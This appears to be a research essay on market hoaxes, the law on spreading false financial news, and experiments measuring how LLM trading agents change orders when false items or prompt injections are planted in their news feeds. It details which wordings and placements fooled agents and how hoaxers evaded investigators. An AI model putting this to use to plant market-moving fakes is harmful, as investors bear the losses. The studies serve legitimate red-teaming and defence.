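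Robert Murray, a mechanical engineer from Virginia, read an article about the Avon case a few days before he tried the same thing. He applied for access to EDGAR as an officer of "ABM Capital" and on November 9, 2016 filed an offer for the fitness tracker maker Fitbit at about $12.50 a share. When the filing became public the next day, the price rose from $8.55 to as much as $9.27, according to *Virginia Man Arrested And Charged In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. By the same rough calculation as for Avon, traders gave this bid a little under a one-in-five chance.

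Minutes before filing, Murray had bought call options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. The SEC (2017) put his profit at about $3,100. A partner, Mark Burns, bought options at the same time and made about $13,000, according to the SEC (2019). Burns had to return his profit with interest and pay a $60,000 penalty. The SEC (2018) reports that Murray went to prison for two years. Associated Press (2018) quotes the judge explaining that "so much of our financial well-being depends on a well-functioning capital market".

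Unlike these hoaxers, who each needed one large price move, a group of at least five people made more money from over 100 small ones. Between December 2017 and January 2020, they invented rumours, mostly about mergers and acquisitions, and spread them through real-time financial news services, chat rooms and message boards. According to the SEC (2020), Barton Ross, a former day trader, made up rumours and made nearly $36,000 trading around at least 49 of them, or about $730 each. Mark Melnick, who hosted a trading webcast, learned in advance which companies the rumours would name and told his subscribers. The SEC (2021) found that he made over $374,000. The SEC (2023) accused Milan Patel of playing the central role, using contacts at news services to place the rumours and making more than $1 million. It also charged Anthony Salandra and Charles Parrino, who had supplied Patel with rumours.

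This scheme is the closest precedent for planting content in the feeds that AI trading agents read. The group spread short, believable rumours through paid services that traders had reason to trust. None caused a crash that would have led anyone to look for a hoaxer, and the group kept going for two years.

Tiny companies are another easy target. The SEC (2021) obtained a judgment against Andrew Fassari, who bought more than 41 million shares of a defunct company, Arcis Resources, and then tweeted false statements about it under the name @OCMillionaire.

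### Working back from the trades

Investigators can start from the false text or from the trades. Jakob's e-mail led to him within hours. People who planted later fakes used false names and invented firms. Murray, who had studied earlier cases in which internet addresses gave people away, made his connection appear to come from a company in Napa, California. But anyone who wants to profit from a fake still needs a brokerage account, and the broker usually knows who controls it.

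Investigators search the trades for accounts that took a position shortly before the false claim became public and closed it at a profit shortly afterwards. Murray's options expired on November 11, two days after he bought them, and paid off only if the price was above a level near or above the price at the time of purchase. Few people would buy such options without expecting news, and he bought his minutes before the false filing. Investigators then had to connect the trader with the text. It helped that Murray had used the e-mail account behind the filing to look up how EDGAR works and to search for similar schemes.

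One well-timed trade can be luck, so patterns across several hoaxes are better evidence. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit in 2015, credited "parallel trading analysis" with finding the people behind the Avon filing. The SEC didn't explain the method, but it probably involves looking for accounts that made well-timed trades around several hoaxes. Suppose that one account in a hundred sells at a good moment during any one spike by luck. If the spikes are unrelated, only one account in a million would do so in all of three spikes. Nedev was linked to three hoaxes, and the rumour group traded around more than 100.

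Real accounts don't behave this independently. Some people trade every spike, and Melnick's subscribers may well have bought what he bought, at the same time, without knowing the rumours were false. Trades made before the rumour, messages about it, or information from an accomplice can distinguish the planter from other traders. Ross and Melnick both agreed to cooperate, and Patel was the last of the five people the SEC charged.

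Craig's trades were much harder to spot than Murray's. He bought after the prices had dropped, as an ordinary bargain hunter might, and his Audience purchase came to only $3,549. AI agents could make someone like Craig even harder to find, because if thousands of them trade within seconds of a false story, one more account doing the same won't stand out. An account that took its position ten minutes before the story would still be noticeable.

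### Planters this method misses

Someone who plants fake news but never trades on it leaves no evidence in the trading records, so investigators have only the text and the account that posted it. The hackers who took over AP's account, for example, seem to have wanted attention. A competitor or an angry former employee might also want a company's share price to fall without trading its stock.

Trading from abroad slows investigators down. The SEC caught both Nedev and Craig, who lived outside the United States, but Nedev had used US brokerage accounts, which a New York court could freeze at once. If he had held the same contracts with a broker in a country that doesn't cooperate with the SEC, the agency might have seen the price move and never learned who profited.

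A planter can also trade something related to the target. Options and contracts for difference on the company don't hide much, because they are tied to it by name. A competitor's shares, a fund or a commodity would hide more, but the planter would need more money to make the same profit. If a fund keeps 2% of its money in a company whose shares fall by 20% on a false story, the fund loses 0.4%, so betting against it takes 50 times as much money as betting against the company. That would have been too much for Murray or Craig, but not for a well-funded group.

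The public record is also biased because it consists mostly of people whom regulators caught, many of them careless and trading small sums. We can't tell from it how many careful planters got away.

### Rumours written with AI

Sun Zheyuan, a Chinese investor, traded soda ash (a raw material for glass) and wrote articles about a company that produces it. On November 28, 2023, he used a Baidu blog account to publish four similar articles claiming that a boiler had failed at the company's factory in Inner Mongolia and that repairs would take at least half a year. Two evenings later he published 13 more, claiming that an earthquake had damaged the factory. He generated all of them with an AI tool from rumours he had found online. 中国互联网联合辟谣平台's *用AI编造期货市场“小作文”，监管出手重罚* (2026), a notice from China's official rumour-debunking site, gives the posting times, which show that he published the second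 batch in 42 minutes.

The articles had drawn only about 8,800 views by the day after each batch, but some investors asked the company whether the story was true, and others reported Sun to the regulator's hotline. He made 85,028.85 yuan (about $12,000) trading soda ash futures. On August 3, 2026, the Sichuan office of China's securities regulator confiscated the profit and fined him 400,000 yuan. Trading a related asset did not protect Sun, because the complaints were about the articles and led to him as the person who had posted them.

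Sun doesn't seem to have argued that "the AI wrote it", although the case has a reputation for settling whether that is a defence. 金融界's *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026) lists his five arguments: the offence was minor and harmless, he was not at fault, his profits did not come from the false information, he had a mental illness and had cooperated, and the investigation had taken too long. The regulator rejected all five. According to 王's *重罚！用AI批量编造“小作文”获利八万五* (2026), it treated his use of AI as evidence against him because deliberately generating many false articles showed clear intent. In 央视财经's state television report *用AI编“小作文”炒期货！他被罚约48.5万元* (2026), staff of the Sichuan office said Sun had fabricated the articles with the help of an AI tool.

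The defence did fail in a Beijing case three months earlier. Feng Pengpeng had published a false article about large new chip orders for a listed company, and Ban Keke rewrote it in more exaggerated terms. Ban asked for leniency partly because AI had generated the text. The Beijing regulator refused and fined Ban 250,000 yuan, more than 1,400 times the gain of 173.70 yuan. Feng paid 200,000 yuan. Bai Yaohua, a lawyer quoted by 金融界, explains that an AI tool has no legal personality, so its user is responsible for what it produces.

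When calculating Sun's profit, the regulator counted everything he made on soda ash futures while he was spreading the rumours, and he could not escape by arguing that the price had moved for other reasons. This makes a case far easier to prove when real and false news are moving a price at the same time. Human forgers face similar fines in China. 王 reports that in 2023 an investor paid a fine of 200,000 yuan after changing a real news story about iron ore to be about soda ash.

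### What prosecutors have to prove

The main US law against planting fake press releases and filings is section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, together with Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under it. Section 9(a) of the same act deals more specifically with manipulation, and section 9(a)(4) covers false statements. Prosecutors often add a charge of wire fraud, a general crime of deception by electronic communication. In the European Union, Article 12(1)(c) of the Market Abuse Regulation covers false information. The table compares what each law requires.

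| Element | Rule 10b-5 | Section 9(a)(4) | Wire fraud | EU Article 12(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | An untrue statement or other deception in connection with buying or selling securities | A false statement about a security | A scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using electronic communication | Spreading information, including rumours, that gives false signals or is likely to make a price artificial |
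| Importance | The falsehood must be material | The falsehood must be material | The falsehood must be material | The likely effect on market signals or the price |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive; lower courts also accept serious recklessness | Purpose of inducing trades, with knowledge or good reason to believe that the statement is false | Intent to defraud | The person knew, or should have known, that the information was false |
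| Must the planter trade? | No | Yes, or offer to trade | No, but the scheme must aim at someone's money or property | No |

Murray's case meets every element of Rule 10b-5. The bid was an untrue statement, any Fitbit shareholder would have cared about it, he knew it was false, and it concerned a security that people were trading. He would have broken the rule even without buying an option. US courts have held since the 1960s that a false statement can be "in connection with" trading when it is likely to influence investors, whether or not the speaker trades. The SEC also doesn't have to show that any particular investor relied on the statement, though investors who sue for their own losses must show that they did.

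In announcing these cases, the SEC didn't mention section 9(a), probably because Rule 10b-5 covers the same conduct with fewer conditions. It did cite section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, parts of which require only negligence. For the false Avon and Fitbit bids, the SEC also invoked Rule 14e-8, which bans announcing a takeover offer that the bidder doesn't intend to make. For futures, such as the e-mini, the CFTC has an anti-fraud rule modelled on Rule 10b-5.

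Wire fraud also applies to Murray's conduct, and prosecutors charged him with it. It applies less clearly to a hoaxer who wants only chaos, because the scheme must target someone's money or property. Securities fraud and wire fraud each carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

### The liability of news services

There is more dispute over what happens to a news service that spreads someone else's hoax. At 4:05 p.m. on November 22, 2016, Bloomberg's "speed desk" in Paris, which turns press releases into instant headlines, received an e-mail that appeared to come from Vinci, a large French construction company. It reported accounting irregularities, a loss instead of a profit, and the dismissal of the finance chief. Bloomberg published the first headlines 64 seconds later, and Vinci's shares fell 18.28%. Bloomberg started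 withdrawing the headlines at 4:14, but Vinci's denial didn't appear on its website until 5:02. Investors who had sold because of the headlines lost €6.5 million, according to *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, one of France's highest courts.

The French markets regulator, the AMF, opened an inquiry the next day and later split it into one on Bloomberg and one on trading in Vinci shares, according to its *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019). Nobody has identified or prosecuted the hoaxers, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Bloomberg v. AMF*, but the regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million. The Paris appeal court cut the fine to €3 million, as the AMF notes, and the Cour de cassation upheld that amount in February 2024.

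The main issue was whether Bloomberg "should have known" the news was false. Bloomberg had neither profited nor meant to mislead anyone, so it argued that it was protected by Article 21 of the EU regulation, which requires authorities to take press freedom and journalists' professional rules into account. The court disagreed. It held that journalists who follow their profession's rules are protected even if the news is false, but those who fail to check can be fined, and those who profit or intend to mislead lose the special protection altogether.

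The court then listed what the journalists had missed. The release used sensational language and legal phrases typical of English, although Vinci sent Bloomberg releases only in French. Vinci had published healthy results less than a month before. The e-mail cited a web domain that was not the company's, and the release did not appear on Vinci's real website. The journalists admitted they had not read all 590 words before the first headline. Bloomberg also had an internal list of past hoaxes and software that flagged unfamiliar senders.

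Press groups objected that a rule meant to protect journalists had become a reason to punish them. Their concern about incentives is fair, since the organisation that corrected the story first was fined while the forgers paid nothing, but the checks the court listed would have taken little effort.

American law is much more lenient toward news services. Emulex investors sued Internet Wire and Bloomberg for passing on Jakob's release, but a federal court in New York dismissed the case in 2001 because the investors had not shown intent or recklessness, and carelessness is not enough under Rule 10b-5. CNBC and Reuters would therefore probably not be liable under that rule for the false tariff headline of April 2025. Under the French reading, a European newsroom that repeated such a claim without checking it could be liable.

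Neither system has clear rules for a service that collects social media posts and passes them to AI agents. In Europe, Article 21 would protect such a service only if it could show that it was doing journalism or another form of media expression. Otherwise, only the "should have known" test would remain, and a company that sells unverified posts as trading signals might find that test hard to pass.

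### When a program is the one deceived

Most planted content will raise no new legal problem, because people read it too. If a false report about a chief executive's arrest fools 10,000 agents and 50 human traders, a prosecutor can base a case on the 50 traders. The agents' customers are also people, and they bear the losses. The law already applies to those who use programs to manipulate others. In 2014 the SEC applied Rule 10b-5 to Athena Capital Research, a high-speed trading firm whose algorithm pushed closing prices in its favour. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

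The difficult case is text that only programs see or act on, such as a clause hidden in a headline. One part of Rule 10b-5 bans conduct that deceives "any person", and a defendant could argue that no person was deceived. Two appeals court decisions weaken that argument but don't settle the question. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), about a man accused of hacking into a server to read a company's results early, the court held that misrepresenting one's identity to a computer system could count as deception, but that merely exploiting a flaw in the software might be theft instead. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the court upheld the fraud and spoofing convictions of a trader whose fake orders had misled firms that traded by computer. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to a machine, even if no human is involved.

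Materiality is harder to establish under Rule 10b-5, where a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A reasonable investor reading a headline would not care about invisible characters in it, since they convey nothing to a human. But a reasonable investor who owns an AI trading agent would want to know that those characters would make it sell. The second reading seems better because it is based on the investor's actual decision, which was to let a model read the news. It also fits with how courts tend to treat a price reaction as evidence that information mattered.

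On that reading, an obvious joke becomes material merely because badly built agents sell on it. The intent requirement would usually protect the joker, since someone who expected readers to laugh did not mean to deceive them. But it would not protect someone who had tested popular agents, found that they sold on the joke, and bet against the stock before posting it.

The EU rule avoids most of this because Article 12(1)(c) depends on false signals or an artificial price, and a price is just as artificial when programs caused it. A European prosecutor would still have to show that the planter knew or should have known that the content was false or misleading, which could be disputed if the hidden text made no factual claim.

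## Turning past reactions into testable predictions

Hoaxes are an imperfect guide to how markets react to false news in general, because the hoaxer chooses the company, the story and the timing. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes research on sites where ordinary investors write about companies, which found that fake articles clustered in the days before quarterly earnings reports, when interest and uncertainty are highest, and lost their influence once the real figures came out. A price move after such an article therefore partly reflects the writer's timing. The hoaxer's trades also affect the price. In *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) expect prices to return more fully after a hoax than after an accident, because the hoaxer trades to profit from the reversal.

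When a false report gets out by accident, nobody has chosen the target or taken a position beforehand. Accidents are rarer than hoaxes, but they give a cleaner measure of what false news does by itself.

### What accidental errors did to prices

In December 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On September 7, 2008, the article reportedly appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. It carried no date, so Google News gave it a current one, according to The Register (2008). The next morning an employee of a research firm searched Google News for "bankruptcy 2008", found the story and sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals showed only a headline. Anyone who opened the full article could have seen that it gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares were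 trading at about $12.

The employee sent the summary at about 10:53 a.m., when United was trading at $11.85. The price began to drop sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, 76% below the previous close of $12.30. It had recovered to about $8 by 11:07, when Nasdaq halted trading. Bloomberg didn't carry United's denial until 11:16, so some buyers had evidently checked the story or decided that $3 was too cheap. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, so 90 minutes after the low the shares had regained 93% of what they had lost since 10:53.

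The rest took much longer. United closed at $10.92, and Carvalho and colleagues wanted to know how much of the remaining gap came from the false story. They fitted an equation to six months of earlier prices, in 15-minute steps:

r = c + β₁m + β₂a + β₃o + e

Here r is the return on United's shares, and m, a and o are the returns on the S&P 500, an index of airline shares, and crude oil, all measured relative to a safe interest rate. The constants c and β describe how United normally moved with the other three, and e is the part of United's return that those movements don't explain. Adding up the predicted returns from September 8 onwards gives an estimate of where United would have traded without the story. The real price averaged 19% below that estimate for the rest of the week and didn't catch up until September 16.

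The equation explains only about 40% of the movement in United's shares, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but for three days it was larger than the equation's normal errors. Carvalho and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the slow recovery and found little support for any. The spread was nearly normal by the end of the next trading day, and trading volume stayed high. Lehman Brothers failed a week after the false story, but adding bank shares to the equation hardly changed the result.

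Shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell by 26% to 32% within minutes and closed 2.5% to 5.3% lower. At the low, these four and United had together lost about $3.5 billion in market value, only $1.2 billion of it from United.

The timing of the United story was accidental, but economists chose to study it because the price fell so far. A fairer sample would include errors that didn't move prices. *First to “Read” the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) comes close to this with data from RavenPack, a company that sells automatic ratings of news for trading programs. Within a third of a second of each Dow Jones Newswires item, RavenPack's software scores the item's relevance to every company it mentions, from 0 to 100, and rates the news as good or bad for that company. RavenPack advises customers to ignore items with relevance scores below 90.

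The study compares the relevance scores that customers received between April 2009 and September 2012 with the scores that a later, improved version gave the same articles. If the old version scored an article 90 or more and the new one scored it lower, customers' programs had probably traded on a mistake. On May 23, 2012, for example, a press release announced that SPS Commerce had won an award from the software firm NetSuite. The old version scored the item's relevance to NetSuite at 96, and the new one scored it at 20. NetSuite's share price moved immediately and partly reversed after 30 seconds.

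On average, such mistakes moved a price by about half a basis point (0.005%) in the first five seconds, compared with similar articles from before the service existed. On a $50 share, that is a quarter of a cent. The move began to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly when a fast human could have read the article, and had mostly disappeared after two minutes. The estimated reversal was about as large as the initial move but not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The published version, *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020), describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected.

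United's fall was about 15,000 times larger than this average. The two figures measure different things, since the mislabelled articles were true and the software misread them. The study also covers only one provider, and other firms' programs may have made different mistakes. Even so, it suggests that the famous cases are unusual and that a typical machine misreading has almost no effect on prices.

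Another accident tested how believable a trusted source can make an absurd claim. On October 10, 2017, between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m., Dow Jones Newswires published headlines from a technology test announcing that Google would buy Apple for $9 billion. Apple was worth more than $850 billion (Roush, 2017, *Dow Jones apologizes for fake Newswires story and headlines*). One headline read "DJ Google Says Yay". According to iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple*, the story also claimed that Apple's late co-founder Steve Jobs had suggested the deal in his will, and called Larry Page Google's chief executive, a title he had given up in 2015.

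A Washington Post story reprinted by The Gazette reports that Apple's shares rose to about $158, then fell back to around $155, and that trading programs were the likely buyers. Finextra's *Fake news* found it unclear whether the headlines had any effect, and City A.M.'s *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* called the shares "mostly unmoved". A 2% move is weak evidence that the headlines affected the price, because it came minutes after the market opened, when prices often swing. If programs did buy, they must have reacted to the form of the headline, because a takeover at about 1% of Apple's value would have been terrible news for its shareholders.

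### Paid articles about small companies

False articles can also affect small stocks over much longer periods. In April 2017 the SEC announced a crackdown on schemes in which promoters secretly paid for favourable articles on investment websites. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that the fraudulent articles had increased trading by private investors and raised prices. After the announcement, private investors traded less on all news on these sites, including honest articles. For small firms, trading volume fell by 23.5%. This made shares harder to trade even for companies that had never paid for an article.

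Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018) describes a study that seems to contradict the price effect. The study found no significant difference, over short or long periods, between price reactions to fake articles and to a matched control sample. Advisor Perspectives concludes that the market discounted the fakes, but if the control sample consisted of genuine articles that moved prices, the fakes moved prices about as much. The companies in the fake articles had an average market value of $41.3 million, about a thousandth of the average for companies in the genuine articles.

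### Five predictions about AI agents

These cases, the market-wide false alarms and the single-company hoaxes together suggest five predictions. Each needs a result that would count against it, because otherwise almost any outcome could seem to confirm it.

An AI trading agent will react more to a news item's source and form than to whether it is true. The United story was six years old, but it reached traders through a professional service with nothing to show its age. Traders also learned which ratings to trust. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices followed RavenPack's ratings more closely in industries where the ratings had recently been accurate. Press releases had the largest effect of any type of article, which the team's 2018 draft attributes partly to how easily algorithms can interpret them. To test this prediction, an experimenter could show agents the same claim as an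 anonymous post and as a newswire headline, then replace a false claim with a true one in the same format. If agents treated both sources alike, or acted on true headlines but ignored false ones of the same form, that would be evidence against the prediction.

The first price move will be fast, and most of it will reverse. A reasonable test is whether more than half of the move reverses within an hour of a public correction. United's shares recovered that much before any correction was published. A slide that took hours would count against the prediction, as would a price that stayed near its low after everyone had seen the correction. A full recovery on the same day is too much to expect. Emulex still closed 6.5% down on the day of its hoax. In 1999 a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of PairGain, a telecommunications company. Its shares rose by more than 30% and closed 10.3%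 up, even though the fraud was exposed during the day.

When agents sell on false news, market makers will withdraw their orders, which will deepen the fall in price. Evidence from Toronto after the AP tweet suggests this, as does the RavenPack study. In the five seconds after a relevant article, spreads widened more if RavenPack had labelled the article correctly than if it had missed it, a difference of roughly 5% of the spread. There was no significant difference before the service existed. The United case adds little because its spread data come from the end of each day and can't show what happened at 11:00. Researchers could test the prediction by simulating the same selling twice, first with market makers free to cancel their orders and then with those orders fixed. If the price fell equally far both times, the prediction would be wrong.

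Most losses will fall on people who trade between the false report and the recovery. An owner of 100 United shares who sold at the bottom received $300, while one who waited until 12:30 could get about $1,125. This period can last longer than the crash, since United still traded up to 25% below its estimated price later that week. Large losses among investors who made no trades would count against the prediction. The fall in trading after the SEC exposed the paid articles is a mild example of harm to such investors, although nobody has estimated its cost.

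Small, thinly traded stocks will be easier targets than the index. A given amount of selling moves a thin market further, but it is uncertain whether the agents will sell. If few agents hold shares in tiny companies, or their news feeds rarely cover them, a planted story could fail because too few agents read it. The prediction would be wrong if moving the index by 1% took less effort and money than moving a small stock by 1%. Size alone also doesn't determine how far a stock falls. United was worth about $1.6 billion, yet its shares fell further than those of any company in the hoaxes described earlier.

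### Where the analogy with AI agents is weak

All of this evidence comes from people and conventional programs, and language models differ from both. The table shows which way each difference shifts each prediction. The last column covers gaps in the historical record, which would matter even if AI agents behaved exactly like earlier traders.

| Prediction | Agents can judge plausibility and seek confirmation | Agents act in minutes | Agents may sell whole positions | Few known cases, and failures are missing |
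|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and form outweigh truth | Weaker, if agents check | Weaker, because there is time to check | Little effect | Could go either way |
| Fast move, mostly reversed | Stronger, because fewer agents sell and some may buy | Weaker, because agents sell late | Weaker, unless agents buy back | Weaker, because the record favours reversals |
| Withdrawn liquidity deepens the fall | Little effect, because market makers react to the headline anyway | Weaker, if market makers have returned | Stronger | Could go either way |
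| Losses fall on those who trade in the window | Little effect on who loses, but smaller losses | Stronger, if agents sell during the recovery | Stronger | Weaker, because slow losses attract less notice |
| Small stocks are easier targets | Could go either way | Stronger, because corrections may take longer | Stronger | Could go either way |

A language model that reads the whole Apple story should detect that the price is impossible. The United story would be harder, because an airline that had gone bankrupt before could plausibly go bankrupt again, and the headline contained none of the clues in the article. Searching for confirmation might not have helped, since Google News would have returned the same article with its new date. An agent would have needed a different kind of source, such as a company statement or a court record.

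There is some evidence that software can spot fakes that people miss. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* used articles from Seeking Alpha, an investment website. Readers who commented showed no sign of recognising the fake articles, and the site's editors did only modestly better, but machine-learning programs could identify them. Those programs had whole articles to analyse, however, and a one-line headline contains much less information. An agent may also have little background information for judging a story about a small company. An agent that refuses to act without confirmation would be safe from most false stories about such companies, but it would also miss many true ones.

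Slow agents could sell at a bad time without having caused the crash. An agent that read the United item and sold at 11:05 would have slowed the recovery, since the price had already bounced from its low. Market makers might have returned by then, which would reduce the sale's effect on the price, but the customer would still have received far less than if the agent had waited until 12:30. For a small company, the correction might come hours later, so even slow agents would have time to act on the false story.

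The amount each agent sells may matter more than its speed. A trading firm can limit how much a program stakes on a single headline, and many programs trade on several signals at once. An agent managing a small account might sell all its shares in the company. That would make the initial price drop larger, and if the agent didn't buy back after the story was corrected, the recovery would depend on other buyers. Experiments could measure how often agents do this. Agents that cannot sell short can sell only the shares they hold, which limits their total selling.

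The historical record overrepresents fake stories that moved prices. If 100 people plant stories and only five move a price, the public hears about those five, and planting a story looks far more reliable than it is. We also don't know how many of the failures came from sources that looked trustworthy, so the famous cases could exaggerate or understate how much the source matters. The record also makes price reversals look more common than they are, because a story becomes known as false when someone exposes it, and that usually brings the price back. If nobody exposes the story, it looks like ordinary news and the price may never return.

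The RavenPack study avoids much of this bias because it counts the mislabelled articles whether or not anyone noticed a price move. The tiny average move it found is probably a better guide than the United case to what happens when an agent misreads an ordinary news item. But someone planting fake news can try many stories and needs only one to work, so the rare large reactions matter more than the average when judging attacks.

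## Testing how one AI agent responds to false news

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the false stories beforehand and records every decision, so the results include the stories that failed to fool the agent, which the historical record leaves out. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as a story's source, which is impossible with past cases.

### Measuring a changed decision

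The basic test compares two decisions that differ only in what the agent has read. The experimenter gives the agent a market snapshot and some ordinary news, and records its order as the baseline. The experimenter then adds one false item, changes nothing else, and records the order again. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one comparison isn't enough. For one false item and one stock, the attack success rate (ASR) over R repeats is:

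ASR = (1/R) Σ 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀]

d₀ is the baseline decision and dᵣ is the decision in repeat r. The bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent holds at baseline, then sells in six of ten repeats and holds in the other four, the rate is 60%.

The largest test of this kind is in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026. Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, most of them from their 130-line agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They counted a decision as changed if the action or the number of shares differed from the baseline.

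The agent might change some decisions even without an attack. To check this, Wang and Saxena ran it ten more times on each stock with no false item, and it repeated the baseline decision all 150 times. Random variation therefore explains almost none of the changes they found with this model. However, the check can't show how the agent responds to an added block of harmless text. Adding a true but unimportant item of the same length would have tested this.

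The rate also counts changes the attacker wouldn't want, but there were few of those. In the tests with false reports of specific events, 87% of the 543 changed decisions went in the direction the false item suggested. Most of the others were purchases the agent cancelled after bad news.

### False facts against false instructions

False information changed an average of 62% of decisions across 3,750 runs, while prompt injection changed 14% across 3,000. The way Wang and Saxena sorted the attacks accounts for only a small part of this gap. A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have, and excluding them raises the prompt injection average to 16%. One of the five kinds of false information was partly an instruction, because it also told the agent which evidence to rely on. That kind changed 53% of decisions, so excluding it would raise the false information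 average slightly.

Invented facts worked best, changing 79% of decisions, while vague claims about investors' mood changed 51%. Two invented reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had resigned over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repeat. Ten repeats on one stock add little information beyond the first, so Wang and Saxena treated this result as 15 successes out of 15, which is consistent with a true rate of 78% to 100% on similar stocks.

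In tests on three stocks, Wang and Saxena surrounded a false item with up to 240 other headlines, and the false item still changed the agent's decision every time. However, the extra headlines were general market commentary, so none of them contradicted the false item. False reports about a company other than the one the agent was trading changed only 7% of decisions, mostly when the two were related technology companies.

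In most of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news with a label marking it as adversarial, which no real hoaxer would add. Wang and Saxena reran 12 of the texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, this time as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. These changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 0% with the label to 46% without it, so a labelled test alone would have made the model look immune. The items had also moved to the top of the feed, so the label may not explain the whole difference. An average text would probably change fewer decisions than these 12.

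### Named sources and planned trades

A false report's wording affected the GPT-4o-mini agent as much as its content did. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a false report of an arrest worked every time. Removing either the authority it named or the words that presented it as breaking news cut its success rate to 0%, although the report still claimed an arrest. Describing the report as unconfirmed cut the rate by 60–80%.

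This supports the prediction that an agent reacts more to source and form than to truth, but the evidence is thin. Each version ran only five times, on a single stock. Wang and Saxena included a mention of a trading halt among the source cues, but a halt is itself news, so removing the mention also changed the claim. They also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference. In their own September tests, two newer models sold every time on a report with no source. GPT-4o-mini may depend on source cues more than other models do. This research still lacks the second half of the test, a true report in the same form as a false one.

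The agent's response also depended heavily on the trade it was already planning. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. Wang and Saxena attribute this difference to the real indicators in the prompt, which already justified buying. But their fake panels also favored buying, so an agent already planning to buy had no reason to change its decision. The 12% is therefore a poor measure of resistance. False facts, which could contradict a decision to buy, changed 100% of planned purchases and 69% of planned holds.

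The success rate was 0% when the agent already owned the stock, but the same problem makes this result less reassuring than it looks. The agent had planned to sell in every one of those cases, so bad news could not have caused the sale. The test needs cases in which the agent would otherwise have kept its shares.

Wang and Saxena also varied the trading style in the agent's instructions. Across five stocks and ten false texts, attacks succeeded on average 70% of the time against an aggressive agent, 55% against a medium one and 28% against a conservative one. Every attack on the conservative agent failed for the three stocks it had planned to hold, but 70% succeeded for the two it had planned to buy.

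### Replaying hoaxes that moved real markets

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published a month earlier, includes the missing test of agents that already own shares. Wang and Saxena gave 300 shares in a company to each of three newer, inexpensive models (OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash) and asked for an order. After an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100% of cases and Luna in 77%. Almost every sale covered all 300 shares.

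Luna never traded without a headline, so the false report accounts for all of its sales. The report may not explain all of DeepSeek's sales, because even without a headline, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes, each attributed to its original source. In every run, all three models sold everything after the fake Emulex press release. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold after the AP tweet (99% and 96% of decisions) and the false report of a Pentagon explosion (99% and 90%). Luna held in 318 of its 324 answers to those two hoaxes, and 307 of them included a statement that the item needed confirmation. The fourth hoax was a 2022 tweet announcing free insulin, from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly. Gemini sold in 97% of cases, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

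It makes some sense that Luna treated the AP tweet and the Emulex release differently. Other outlets would quickly report explosions at the White House, so waiting for one of them is reasonable. A company's press release is normally the confirmation investors wait for, and an agent has little reason to doubt one unless it can check the company's own website. But Luna didn't ask for confirmation consistently. In most cases it sold on the SEC report, which named no source and which a careful investor would have wanted to confirm first.

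The AP replay also shows that an agent's memory of an event can look like judgement. In the version described above, Wang and Saxena had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", and Gemini sold in 96% of cases. With the original name, it sold in only 28%. Of the 116 answers in which it didn't sell, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax.

Memory probably explains most of the difference, because the 98 answers make up about 60% of all Gemini's answers to the original tweet. The other 18 might have a different cause, since the tweet called Obama president, which was out of date by 2026, and a careful reader would reject it for that reason. A model's stated reasons are not proof by themselves. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study in which models' explanations did not match the inputs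 that had driven their answers. The change of name is stronger evidence, because Wang and Saxena altered one detail and the decisions changed.

Replays of famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Removing names may not fully fix this, since one study in the survey found that models could work out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Someone planting a false story would write a new one, which no model could remember, so the invented SEC report is a better test. All three models usually sold on it.

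### Why other studies find smaller effects

Other researchers have tested different programs with different kinds of false text. The table sets their results beside the October experiments.

| Study | What made the trades | False text | Effect on decisions | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, October | A simple agent on GPT-4o-mini | Invented items added to the news | 62% changed | An average loss of $309 or gain of $1,309 on $10,000, depending on the attack |
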